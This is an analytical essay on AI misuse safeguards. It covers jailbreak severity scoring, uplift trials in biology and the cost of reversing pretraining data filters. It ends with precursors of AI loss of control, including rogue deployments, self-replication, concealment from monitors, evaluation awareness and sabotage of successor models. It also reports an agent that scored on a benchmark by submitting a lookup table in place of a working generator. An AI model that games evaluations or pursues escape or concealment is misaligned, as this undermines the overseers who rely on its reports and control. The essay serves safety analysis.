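Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the sum into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters may raise the result but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick fix, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another.

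Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A database attack taken from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

The Forum adds capability gain and scope to measure severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery to measure likelihood. It then adds the two results to get a rating from low to critical. A developer should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but its normal policies and ordinary security ratings are enough. The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 yet, and Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is inviting comments until 21 December.

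### Why capability gain limits the total

The risk from a jailbreak depends roughly on four quantities multiplied together:

risk ≈ capability gain × breadth × ease of use × ease of discovery

If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing, its risk is zero, however easy it is to find and use. Severity scores work more like logarithms, where adding scores corresponds to multiplying the quantities they represent. If each point stood for a threefold increase, for example, a jailbreak that scored three points more would be 27 times as risky. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which no score from 0 to 4 can represent, so a simple sum would give a high rating to a well-known, easy-to-use jailbreak that gives attackers nothing.

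Anthropic solves this with a separate rule that stops scoring and assigns CJS-0 if capability gain is zero. In the Forum's framework, capability gain sets both a ceiling and a floor for the other scores. The floor presumably keeps a jailbreak that unlocks very dangerous attacks from getting a low rating just because it is hard to find.

Some invented cases show how much this matters. Suppose a tester spends heavily and steers a model at every step to get it to write an exploit for one known flaw in one brand of office printer. Another tester finds an equally expensive jailbreak that is universal, so the model will search for new flaws and write malware almost as well as it could without safeguards. The table shows both cases' scores on the Forum's four criteria and their totals before any floor or ceiling is applied.

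| Invented jailbreak | Capability gain | Scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow printer exploit, kept secret | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Universal jailbreak, kept secret | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| The same universal jailbreak, posted online | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Public prompt for attacks that free tools already perform | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Simply adding the scores would rank the useless public prompt above the secret universal jailbreak. The rule for capability gain moves the useless prompt to the bottom. Posting the universal jailbreak online adds three points to its score even if the model stays the same, so developers have to revise a rating when circumstances change.

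The narrow jailbreak shows a limit of adding scores. If the flaw were previously unknown and affected millions of computers instead of one brand of printer, the jailbreak would still score zero for scope, and its total could rise to only three. Anthropic's provision for raising a rating is therefore essential, but it also means two careful raters could disagree about the most important cases.

### A baseline that other models can move

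Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, so the same jailbreak can become less severe over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today would not help them because every scanner detects it.

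This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it tracks total danger poorly. If two equally capable models were jailbroken in the same month, each developer could point to the other's model as an existing tool and score its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers would now have two powerful models. A company with weak safeguards could lower the ratings of its competitors' jailbreaks in the same way. The Forum's approach permits this, since a jailbreak that helps overload a website scores no gain if less protected models offer equally good help.

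As Tom's Hardware describes it, the Forum's scale for capability gain also uses different comparisons at its two ends. A zero is based on comparing the jailbroken model with other tools, and a three on comparing it with the same model without safeguards, so a jailbreak that fully unlocked a weak model would match both descriptions. The ceiling suggests it should get a zero, but the definition of a three needs to include a gain over other tools.

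The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) still described thresholds for advanced cyber risks as challenging to set and evaluate.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws on security specialists' long experience with a similar problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each software flaw a base score that doesn't fall when attackers find an easier flaw elsewhere. Developers could likewise publish one score for what a jailbroken model can do and another for how much more it can do than named tools as of a stated date. The first would show whether danger was growing, and the second would help developers decide what to fix.

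### Who does the rating

Anthropic's scale would not have settled the June dispute. If Anthropic's tests were right, capability gain was zero and the Amazon jailbreak would have rated CJS-0. If the government believed the gain was real, the two sides would have disagreed about capability gain, the only score that can end the calculation. The rule against lowering a rating doesn't help if a developer starts with a zero.

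Developers have the best access to their models, but they have a commercial interest in low severity ratings. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models across the industry. This would check the claim which only Anthropic has tested so far. The agencies would score how broadly a jailbreak works, how dangerous its results are, how many people can obtain it, and whether it works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended agent task. The last criterion is useful because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is much less useful for a cyberattack with many steps.

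Government raters would have interests of their own, and the June directive gave Anthropic no details it could check. Ratings from both the government and the developer, with the evidence behind them, would be more credible than a rating from either alone. Anthropic has promised to give government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks, and share new defences for independent testing. If it does, officials should be able to make their own rating without relying on the developer's summary.

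CNAS also wants the response to depend on the rating, ranging from fixing one jailbreak to verifying users' identities or, at the extreme, ending public access. In June the government's order led to the end of public access while people still disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has committed to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to banking systems.

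A rating of the model alone can also leave out how a company uses it. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that severity should depend on consequences, such as unauthorised access to data. The same jailbreak may only make a simple chatbot write an offensive paragraph, but it may expose customer records if the model can search a company's database. Neither scale has a separate score for the access a company gives its model.

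### Jailbreaks outside cybersecurity

Both scales cover only cyber misuse, so neither could rate a jailbreak that unlocked only help with biological weapons. If a jailbreak also unlocked help with cyberattacks, the biological help would not raise its rating. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a broader scale from the security programme 0DIN. It covers subjects including illicit drugs and chemical and biological threats, and combines several measures into a score from 0 to 10.

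However, 0DIN's component scores measure how much prohibited content a model produces, not uplift, so a long answer copied from a textbook could score highly. Capability gain is the better criterion, but it is harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity, because a tester can safely try an exploit on an isolated computer but can't safely build a weapon to check advice about it. A biological version of the scale would therefore depend more on expert judgement and uplift studies.

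## From blocked requests to prevented harm

A safeguard can block a request without preventing any harm. The sender may have meant no harm, as is the case for most people whose requests are blocked. An attacker might have failed even with the answer, succeeded without it, or got it from another model. To estimate prevented harm, researchers have to combine safeguard test results with estimates of how often each of these things happens.

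### An invented case with 100 attackers

In a hypothetical example, 100 people a year attempt a serious attack, and 10% succeed with a model's help, compared with 4% using other tools. If the model has no safeguards, all 100 use it and ten succeed on average. If safeguards deny help to 90 of them, the ten who still have it carry out one successful attack, and the other 90 carry out 3.6. The total falls to 4.6, so the safeguards prevent 5.4 successful attacks a year. Perfect safeguards could prevent only six, because four attacks would still succeed with other tools.

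Now another company releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and all 90 attackers switch to it. Ten attacks succeed again. The first company's safeguards work as well as before, but they no longer prevent any harm.

If *N* people attempt an attack, safeguards deny help to a share *b* of them, and a share *s* of those find equally good help elsewhere, the expected number of attacks prevented is

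*N* × *b* × (1 − *s*) × (*p* − *q*)

where *p* is the chance of success with the model's help and *q* the chance without it. A weaker substitute removes only part of the benefit, as the third row of the table shows.

| What the 90 blocked attackers do | Successful attacks expected |
|---|---|
| All go back to other tools (4% succeed) | 4.6 |
| Half find an equally good model, half go back to other tools | 7.3 |
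| All switch to a weaker model (8% succeed) | 8.2 |
| All switch to an equally good model (10% succeed) | 10 |

Attacks on safeguards provide evidence about *b*, and uplift trials provide evidence about *p* − *q*. Neither shows how many attackers would switch.

Even *b* isn't the same as a block rate, because an attacker can reword a blocked question and try again. A project that needs hundreds of answers is harder to complete this way, because it takes many more tries and each try gives a monitor another chance to notice the account.

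### A safety case for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats safeguards as a source of delay, since a persistent attacker may eventually get past them. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to give dangerous help. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. Clymer and colleagues work through an example of the second kind for an imaginary developer.

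The developer asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests for one route to harm. Testers then try to get the requests answered, and the developer plots the number of answers each tester has obtained against the hours spent. Banning the testers' accounts would waste their time, so the developer instead tells them when they would have been banned and adds a delay to their recorded hours. A separate team measures how long that delay should be by trying to get round the identity checks on new accounts.

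The next step is to convert hours into risk. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability that a novice who spends time *t* on an attempt succeeds, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long novices are willing to spend. If there are *a* attempts a year and each success does damage *D* on average, the expected damage per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by slowing the attacker down. A novice who needs *r* answers and can use *Q* a day would need *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards for those answers takes another *E*(*r*) days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days.

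For example, a novice who needs 200 answers and uses ten a day would finish in 20 days. If safeguards add 60 days, finishing takes 80. Suppose half of novices would keep going for 20 days but only a tenth would keep going for 80. The safeguards would then cut the number who finish by four-fifths, even though any novice could still finish with enough patience.

Finally, the developer subtracts the damage it estimates would have occurred if it had not released the assistant. The difference is the assistant's uplift, expressed as expected damage, and the developer must keep it below a threshold chosen in advance.

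This method helps interpret the red-teaming results. A universal jailbreak takes time to find but almost none to reuse, so *E*(*r*) rises at first and then stays nearly flat. Clymer and colleagues count only efforts longer than two weeks as attempts, and the UK AI Security Institute's expert spent about seven hours on a well-defended model, which would add less than a tenth to two weeks of full-time work. A novice would take longer than the expert, and bans and fixes could force them to start again. But once someone posts a working jailbreak online, a novice can skip the search.

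For this reason, the imaginary developer keeps testing after release and fixes any dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out an attack. A fix within a month would come too late to stop data thefts that take only hours, like those Anthropic described in 2026. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that happen quickly or need only a few requests.

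They also call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Only the testers' hours come from attacks on the safeguards, while the number of attempts, the damage and the novices' patience come from expert judgement. An error in any of these judgements could easily outweigh the difference between five and seven hours of red-teaming.

A more basic weakness is that attackers in the model never switch to a rival assistant. They send the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded assistant, but take longer. A developer could include rivals when it estimates the damage that would occur without its own assistant. But in the invented case with an equally good unguarded rival, that damage would already be ten successful attacks a year, so the developer could remove all its safeguards and still report no uplift. Two developers could each use the other's assistant as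 an excuse, as they could with the severity scores for jailbreaks.

### What uplift trials have found

In the hypothetical case, a model's help raises the chance of success from 4% to 10%. Trials with volunteers show how uncertain such an assumption is.

In the UK AI Security Institute's study of virus-recovery protocols, a model multiplied non-experts' odds of success by 4.7. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of probabilities only if success is rare.

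Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. With language models, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without models on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored higher by themselves than novices did with them, which suggests that novices were not using them as effectively as possible. However, the ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds took the written and multiple-choice tests, so much of this evidence comes from many answers by a few people.

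The effect was much smaller in laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. Over eight weeks, the participants used a harmless stand-in to attempt tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

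Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial can't show whether models lowered the success rate or greatly raised it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the invented case's ratio of 2.5.

The participants' partial progress is more informative. Participants with models did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the results across tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after the trial.

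The written and laboratory results are compatible. A model can write a good protocol in seconds, but the novice still has to keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also gave many of them wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may get these right, so its result may understate the help available now. Transformer quotes a statement by the UK AI Security Institute that, in its internal studies, "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an ...", but the statement gives no estimate of how many would have succeeded without one.

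All three studies compared people with and without access to models, so they measured how much the models helped, not the effect of safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. This suggests the safeguards denied help to few of them, but it rests on self-reports about models from 2025. Comparing the two studies' success rates would not isolate the effect of safeguards either, because the tasks were so different.

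A direct trial would randomly assign novices to the guarded or unguarded version of the same model. The tasks would have to be harmless, so the developer would need to extend its safeguards to treat them as dangerous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 10% to 4.6%, the trial would need about 360 participants in each group, nearly five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A third group, given the guarded model but free to use any other, would show how much of the benefit remained when people could switch.

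### Filtering what an open-weight model learns

Users can remove most safeguards from an open-weight model, so it can become an unguarded substitute for a model that blocks their requests. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because an attacker has to find the removed material and train the model on it. Researchers therefore measure a filter's durability by how much further training it takes to restore the missing ability.

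For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dual-use biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the removed material. By comparison, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo safeguards that developers add after the main training, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

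That is a large improvement, but the attack is still cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the longer fine-tuning would take about ten hours on one high-end processor and cost roughly $50. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training texts and knows how to fine-tune a model. For many novices, those requirements are probably bigger obstacles than the price.

Filters also remove only part of a capability. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed information about weapons of mass destruction from training data. On a test of harmful knowledge, this reduced the model's margin above random guessing by 33%. If the test had four options per question, for example, a model that scored 55% would drop to about 45%, still well above the 25% it could get by chance. The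 model kept its useful abilities. An attacker may also be able to supply the missing information by pasting documents into the prompt.

Filtering is particularly important for specialised biological models, many of which are public and small enough to modify cheaply. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 95% of frontier language models had some safeguards, but only 1.4% of the other biological models did.

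Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

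The filter mainly affected skill on viral proteins, and it worked better on larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, skill at predicting viral mutations rose only 36% as much with the filter as without it, while skill on non-viral proteins rose 99% as much. This is encouraging because it would be hard to persuade developers to use a filter that damaged ordinary research.

However, fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. At the researchers' prices, the computing cost about $14 for a model with 650 million parameters and between $47 and $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. However, they trained each model only once, and the largest is far smaller than a frontier language model.

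The loss of ability was also uneven, which the averages don't show. Most of it concerned retroviruses, while predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. Further training on measurements of non-viral proteins alone, which the filter permits, closed 63% of the gap in predicting viral mutations. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that simple probes could still find useful signals inside filtered models.

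None of this measures biological risk directly. A model that predicts viral mutations better may not be much more useful to an attacker, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no test yet connects the two. They conclude that developers may also need to restrict access to the models or to the data that would undo the filter. Restricting the data is plausible because their models needed data from a viral family to become good at modelling it. But most of that data is already public for protein models.

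### Can coding agents rebuild a restricted tool?

Some developers keep a biological tool's code and parameters private and let only approved users run it. This works only if outsiders can't easily build a copy. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether coding agents could build one. They gave each agent the training data, 12 hours on one modest graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. The agents had no internet access.

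The researchers chose three tools of increasing complexity and compared each copy with the original on one measure of performance.

| Tool | Best result, as a share of the original's score | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A closed-source tool for designing molecules | 101.8% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs amino acid sequences for a given protein shape | 112.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

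The agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because it had optimised for the one measure that the test used, which the original developers had no reason to do. For the closed-source tool, that measure was the share of outputs that were chemically valid molecules, so a tool could score well without producing any useful ones.

On RFdiffusion3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored as high as 105.3% by submitting a lookup table of known structures instead of a working generator. The best legitimate attempt reached 60%, and nearly all its structures lacked a feature that is common in natural proteins. Limited computing power may partly explain this, since the tool's own training code scored zero when Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran it within the same limits.

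Publishing less about a tool's design made little difference. On ProteinMPNN, agents averaged 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper. The full paper gave no clear gain on the other two tools. Some agents may have remembered ProteinMPNN from training, since an automated reviewer found possible signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts. It found such signs in only three of 24 attempts on the closed-source tool, so memory is a weaker explanation there.

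This is good evidence that keeping the code private is a weak barrier when the training data is available. It is much weaker evidence about a tool whose developer also withholds the data, because the researchers supplied the data. The only closed-source tool they tested was also the simplest of the three.

The test happened to include a case of substitution, because Claude Fable 5 refused the task and the researchers used other models instead. Claude Opus 5 produced the best copy of ProteinMPNN, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached 97.7% on its best attempt. Fable 5's safeguards worked, but the researchers could still build the tool with other models.

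In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that agents could help people get round safeguards by modifying biological tools as well as by building them. If so, the estimate of $50 for reversing a data filter becomes more worrying, since an agent could supply the fine-tuning skill that the estimate assumes the attacker has, though the attacker would still need the right data.

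### How far open models lag

Open-weight models usually trail the best closed models by several months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that lag was six to ten months. The institute's trends report of December 2025 put the general lag at four to eight months, based on outside data.

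These figures are rough, and the July estimate covers only cyber capability. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart CAISI found that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading closed US models on cyber tasks. In biology, the lag could be longer if open-model developers filter their training data well, or effectively shorter if a cheap specialised tool can do the dangerous part of the work.

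An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack. If a similar lag applies in biology, open models have by now matched the mid-2025 models that helped novices so much in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Stronger safeguards on this year's closed models could then prevent only the additional harm those models make possible, beyond what open models already allow.

### What a delay is worth

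An adaptation buffer, as it is sometimes called, is the period between the first guarded model with a dangerous capability and the first equally capable unguarded one. Supporters of the idea accept that safeguards cannot keep a capability from attackers forever, but they argue that the delay is valuable because defenders can use it to prepare. Clymer and colleagues leave such preparations out of their safety case but explain how they would fit into it. Defenders can reduce an attack's chance of success or the damage it does, for instance by using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure.

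In the invented case, an unguarded model adds six successful attacks a year. If defenders need six months to cancel the advantage it gives attackers, the model adds three attacks before they do. Safeguards that deny help to 90% of attackers would prevent 1.8 of those three attacks with a four-month buffer and 2.7 with a six-month buffer. If defenders never adapt, the four-month buffer also prevents 1.8 attacks, but the model adds six every year after that. A buffer therefore prevents a large share of the harm only if it lasts about as long as defenders need to adapt.

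A buffer of a few months helps defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology. A company can often fix a known flaw within weeks, and programmes such as Project Glasswing give defenders a strong model before the public gets one. Vaccines and new laboratory controls usually take much longer, so the buffer covers less of the time they need.

The main objection is that attackers will switch models, and some will not have to wait for an open one. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for models from xAI and Google DeepMind but none for those from Anthropic and OpenAI. For an attacker who needs only a capability that all four companies' models have, the buffer may already be zero. And someone preparing a biological attack over a year or more loses little by waiting five months for a suitable open model.

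An attacker who switches to one of the largest open models, however, needs expensive hardware or a rented server, and may need some skill to remove the model's refusals. The group behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign used Claude in 2025 and disguised its requests, even though open models were available. At least one capable group therefore preferred a frontier model with safeguards. This doesn't show how common that preference is, because a developer can only catch attackers who stay on its service.

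The objection is strongest when a single company claims that its own safeguards prevented harm. It is weaker if every company with a comparable model protects it well, because attackers then have to use an older model or wait. This protection lasts only until a poorly guarded model from any company reaches the dangerous capability, which is a good reason for a minimum standard that applies to all companies.

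Even with such a standard, the lag of open models limits how long the buffer lasts. Defenders who needed six months to prepare for a new cyber capability would have had enough time through most of 2025. By July 2026, when the lag was four to seven months, they might not have had enough.

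## Which capabilities count as precursors of loss of control

To escape human control, an AI system would have to do several difficult things in combination. Researchers therefore work backwards from imagined escapes to identify the abilities required, and test for each one separately as a precursor.

### Working backwards from an escape

Some of the AI agents a company uses for research could end up running where nobody in the company knows about them. For that to happen, the agents would have to pursue an aim their developers did not intend, follow a plan over days or weeks, obtain money or computing power, keep going when people tried to stop them, and avoid notice long enough to do all this.

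Training can give a model an unintended aim. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns an aim that matches the intended one only during training. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Testers can look for reward hacking by setting tasks that contain a loophole.

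Researchers disagree about whether loss of control requires an unintended aim. Stix and colleagues argue that a malfunction could also cause it, so the risk would remain even if developers could give AI systems the right aims. The experiments in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) separate some of the possible causes by varying the pressure on an agent to finish its task, whether its working memory still contains the operator's restrictions, and whether it has an opportunity to break them. An agent that has lost track of a restriction may break it while trying to do what it was told.

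Testers measure planning by giving models long tasks. Few researchers doubt that an escape would take some planning, but they disagree about how capable the system would have to be. Stix and colleagues found that some researchers tie loss of control to superintelligence, while Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Tests on today's models could give useful warning if Russell is right, but they would be much less useful for judging how close the danger is if only a superintelligence could escape.

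Testers have checked whether a model could obtain resources by giving it tasks such as renting a server. This ability matters most if the model leaves its developer's computers. An agent inside an AI company already runs on expensive computers and might only need to use them without permission.

Tests of persistence cover self-replication and self-preservation (attempts to resist shutdown). Uuk and colleagues divide self-replication into copying the model's parameters to an outside server and adapting to the new environment. One scenario in Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires neither self-replication nor self-preservation. A model that does much of the work inside an AI company could manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence on whether they are safe. The damage would then continue in the next model even if people retired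 the first one on schedule.

Avoiding notice involves deception and situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. Evaluation awareness is one form of situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2022 argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that a model that understands it is in training could behave well to gain trust, then seize power once people rely on it. Concealment seems the hardest step to skip, because people can usually reverse sabotage they notice early. But an agent that controlled a power grid could openly do lasting harm before anyone reacted.

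### Lists of abilities, or means, motive and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for their report, but its published tests focus on a narrower set, mainly self-replication and sandbagging. Uuk and colleagues drew eight properties from published accounts of how AI systems might seek power. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, sorts its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). The table matches all three to the steps of an escape.

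| Step | Bengio and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue an unintended aim | Not on the list; treated separately as a propensity | Goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking | Motive |
| Plan over a long period | Agentic capabilities | Agency | Means |
| Obtain money and computing power | Agentic capabilities, persuasion | Agency, persuasion | Means |
| Persist when people try to stop it | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Autonomous replication, self-preservation | Means, motive, opportunity |
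| Avoid notice | Deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, oversight evasion | Strategic deception, situational awareness | Means, opportunity |

Theory of mind here means the ability to predict what people believe and want. Bengio and colleagues define every capability by a system's observable behavior, so none of the tests depends on whether the system is conscious.

Neither list has a separate entry for acquiring resources, although the theory behind both predicts that resources are useful for almost any goal. Uuk and colleagues also mix capabilities with propensities. They say they focus mostly on capabilities, but a model may or may not be inclined to resist shutdown, and telling it to resist in a test doesn't show whether it is.

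Lists like these help testers decide what to measure, but are less useful for judging how close a system is to escaping. Uuk and colleagues chose not to combine their eight properties into one estimate because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact. A system that scores high on seven and low on the eighth could be nearly dangerous, or lacking the eighth could make it safe.

METR's scheme starts from an outcome, a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly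 robust. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR says the agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This is more informative than a list of scores because it describes how far an attempt could get. It also depends on the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have left the exercise without public notice, and METR admits that it omitted some unflattering claims that were not solidly defensible or very relevant.

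Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar argument in different words. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, means) and very unlikely to have severe and pervasive undetected misalignment (motive), and that monitoring and other precautions would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder misalignment (opportunity). Anthropic's earlier *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), for Claude Mythos Preview, divided covert capabilities into opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action.

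This structure is useful because the absence of any one of the three conditions is enough to prevent the harm. But the conditions, like stacked safeguards, are probably not independent. A more capable model has greater means and is better at getting past monitors. It is also better at recognising tests, which weakens the evidence about its motives. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limitation of its August argument, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

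### What access and permissions can settle

Stix and colleagues advise focusing on a system's setting, tools and permissions. In practice, this means following the principle of least privilege, where a company grants only the permissions a task requires. An agent that drafts replies to customers needs to read their messages, but not to delete them or send money. The company would be stricter still in settings such as power grids, the military or AI research.

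They start with access because people can control it now, not because it matters more than a model's traits. This is a good practical argument, since a company can check a list of permissions in an afternoon, and the list stays the same even if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Limits on access work only while the system can't extend its own access. Stix and colleagues warn that a future system might manipulate people into granting it more tools or permissions, and a model skilled at hacking might gain them without anyone's approval. How far a company can rely on permissions therefore depends on the capabilities that permissions were meant to make less important. Stix and colleagues also expect commercial and strategic pressure to widen access over time, until some systems have enough access that a malfunction or an unintended aim could lead to loss of control. They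 call this a state of vulnerability, and think society would then have to prevent any such trigger indefinitely.

### From a test result to a decision

A precursor test should lead to action when a model reaches a threshold in its developer's frontier safety framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, has two thresholds related to autonomy. A model reaches the misalignment threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough to plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely. This definition combines traits with access, as Stix and colleagues would presumably want. A model reaches the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly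 in part because of automation.

At the misalignment threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems won't commit such sabotage, but its own commitment is weaker. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company will describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices. It promises to delay development until it can make the stronger argument only if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

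A worse result may therefore change little beyond the published risk assessment. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which does not automatically trigger a pause. Outside reviewers can at least check the reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

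Other developers set their thresholds differently. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set High and Critical thresholds for AI self-improvement, but treated long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards as research categories without thresholds. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework focused more on oversight. A model reached its lower threshold for "instrumental reasoning" when it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that the company could not rule out the model undermining human control.

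None of these versions had a separate threshold for self-replication, although both lists of precursors include it. The omission is defensible if the main worry is sabotage inside a company, where a model doesn't need to copy itself elsewhere. But without a separate threshold, a clear improvement in self-replication might not trigger anything by itself.

The EU Code of Practice lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate. It sets no common capability threshold. Companies that sign it define their own risk levels and must allow a safety margin for uncertain tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.

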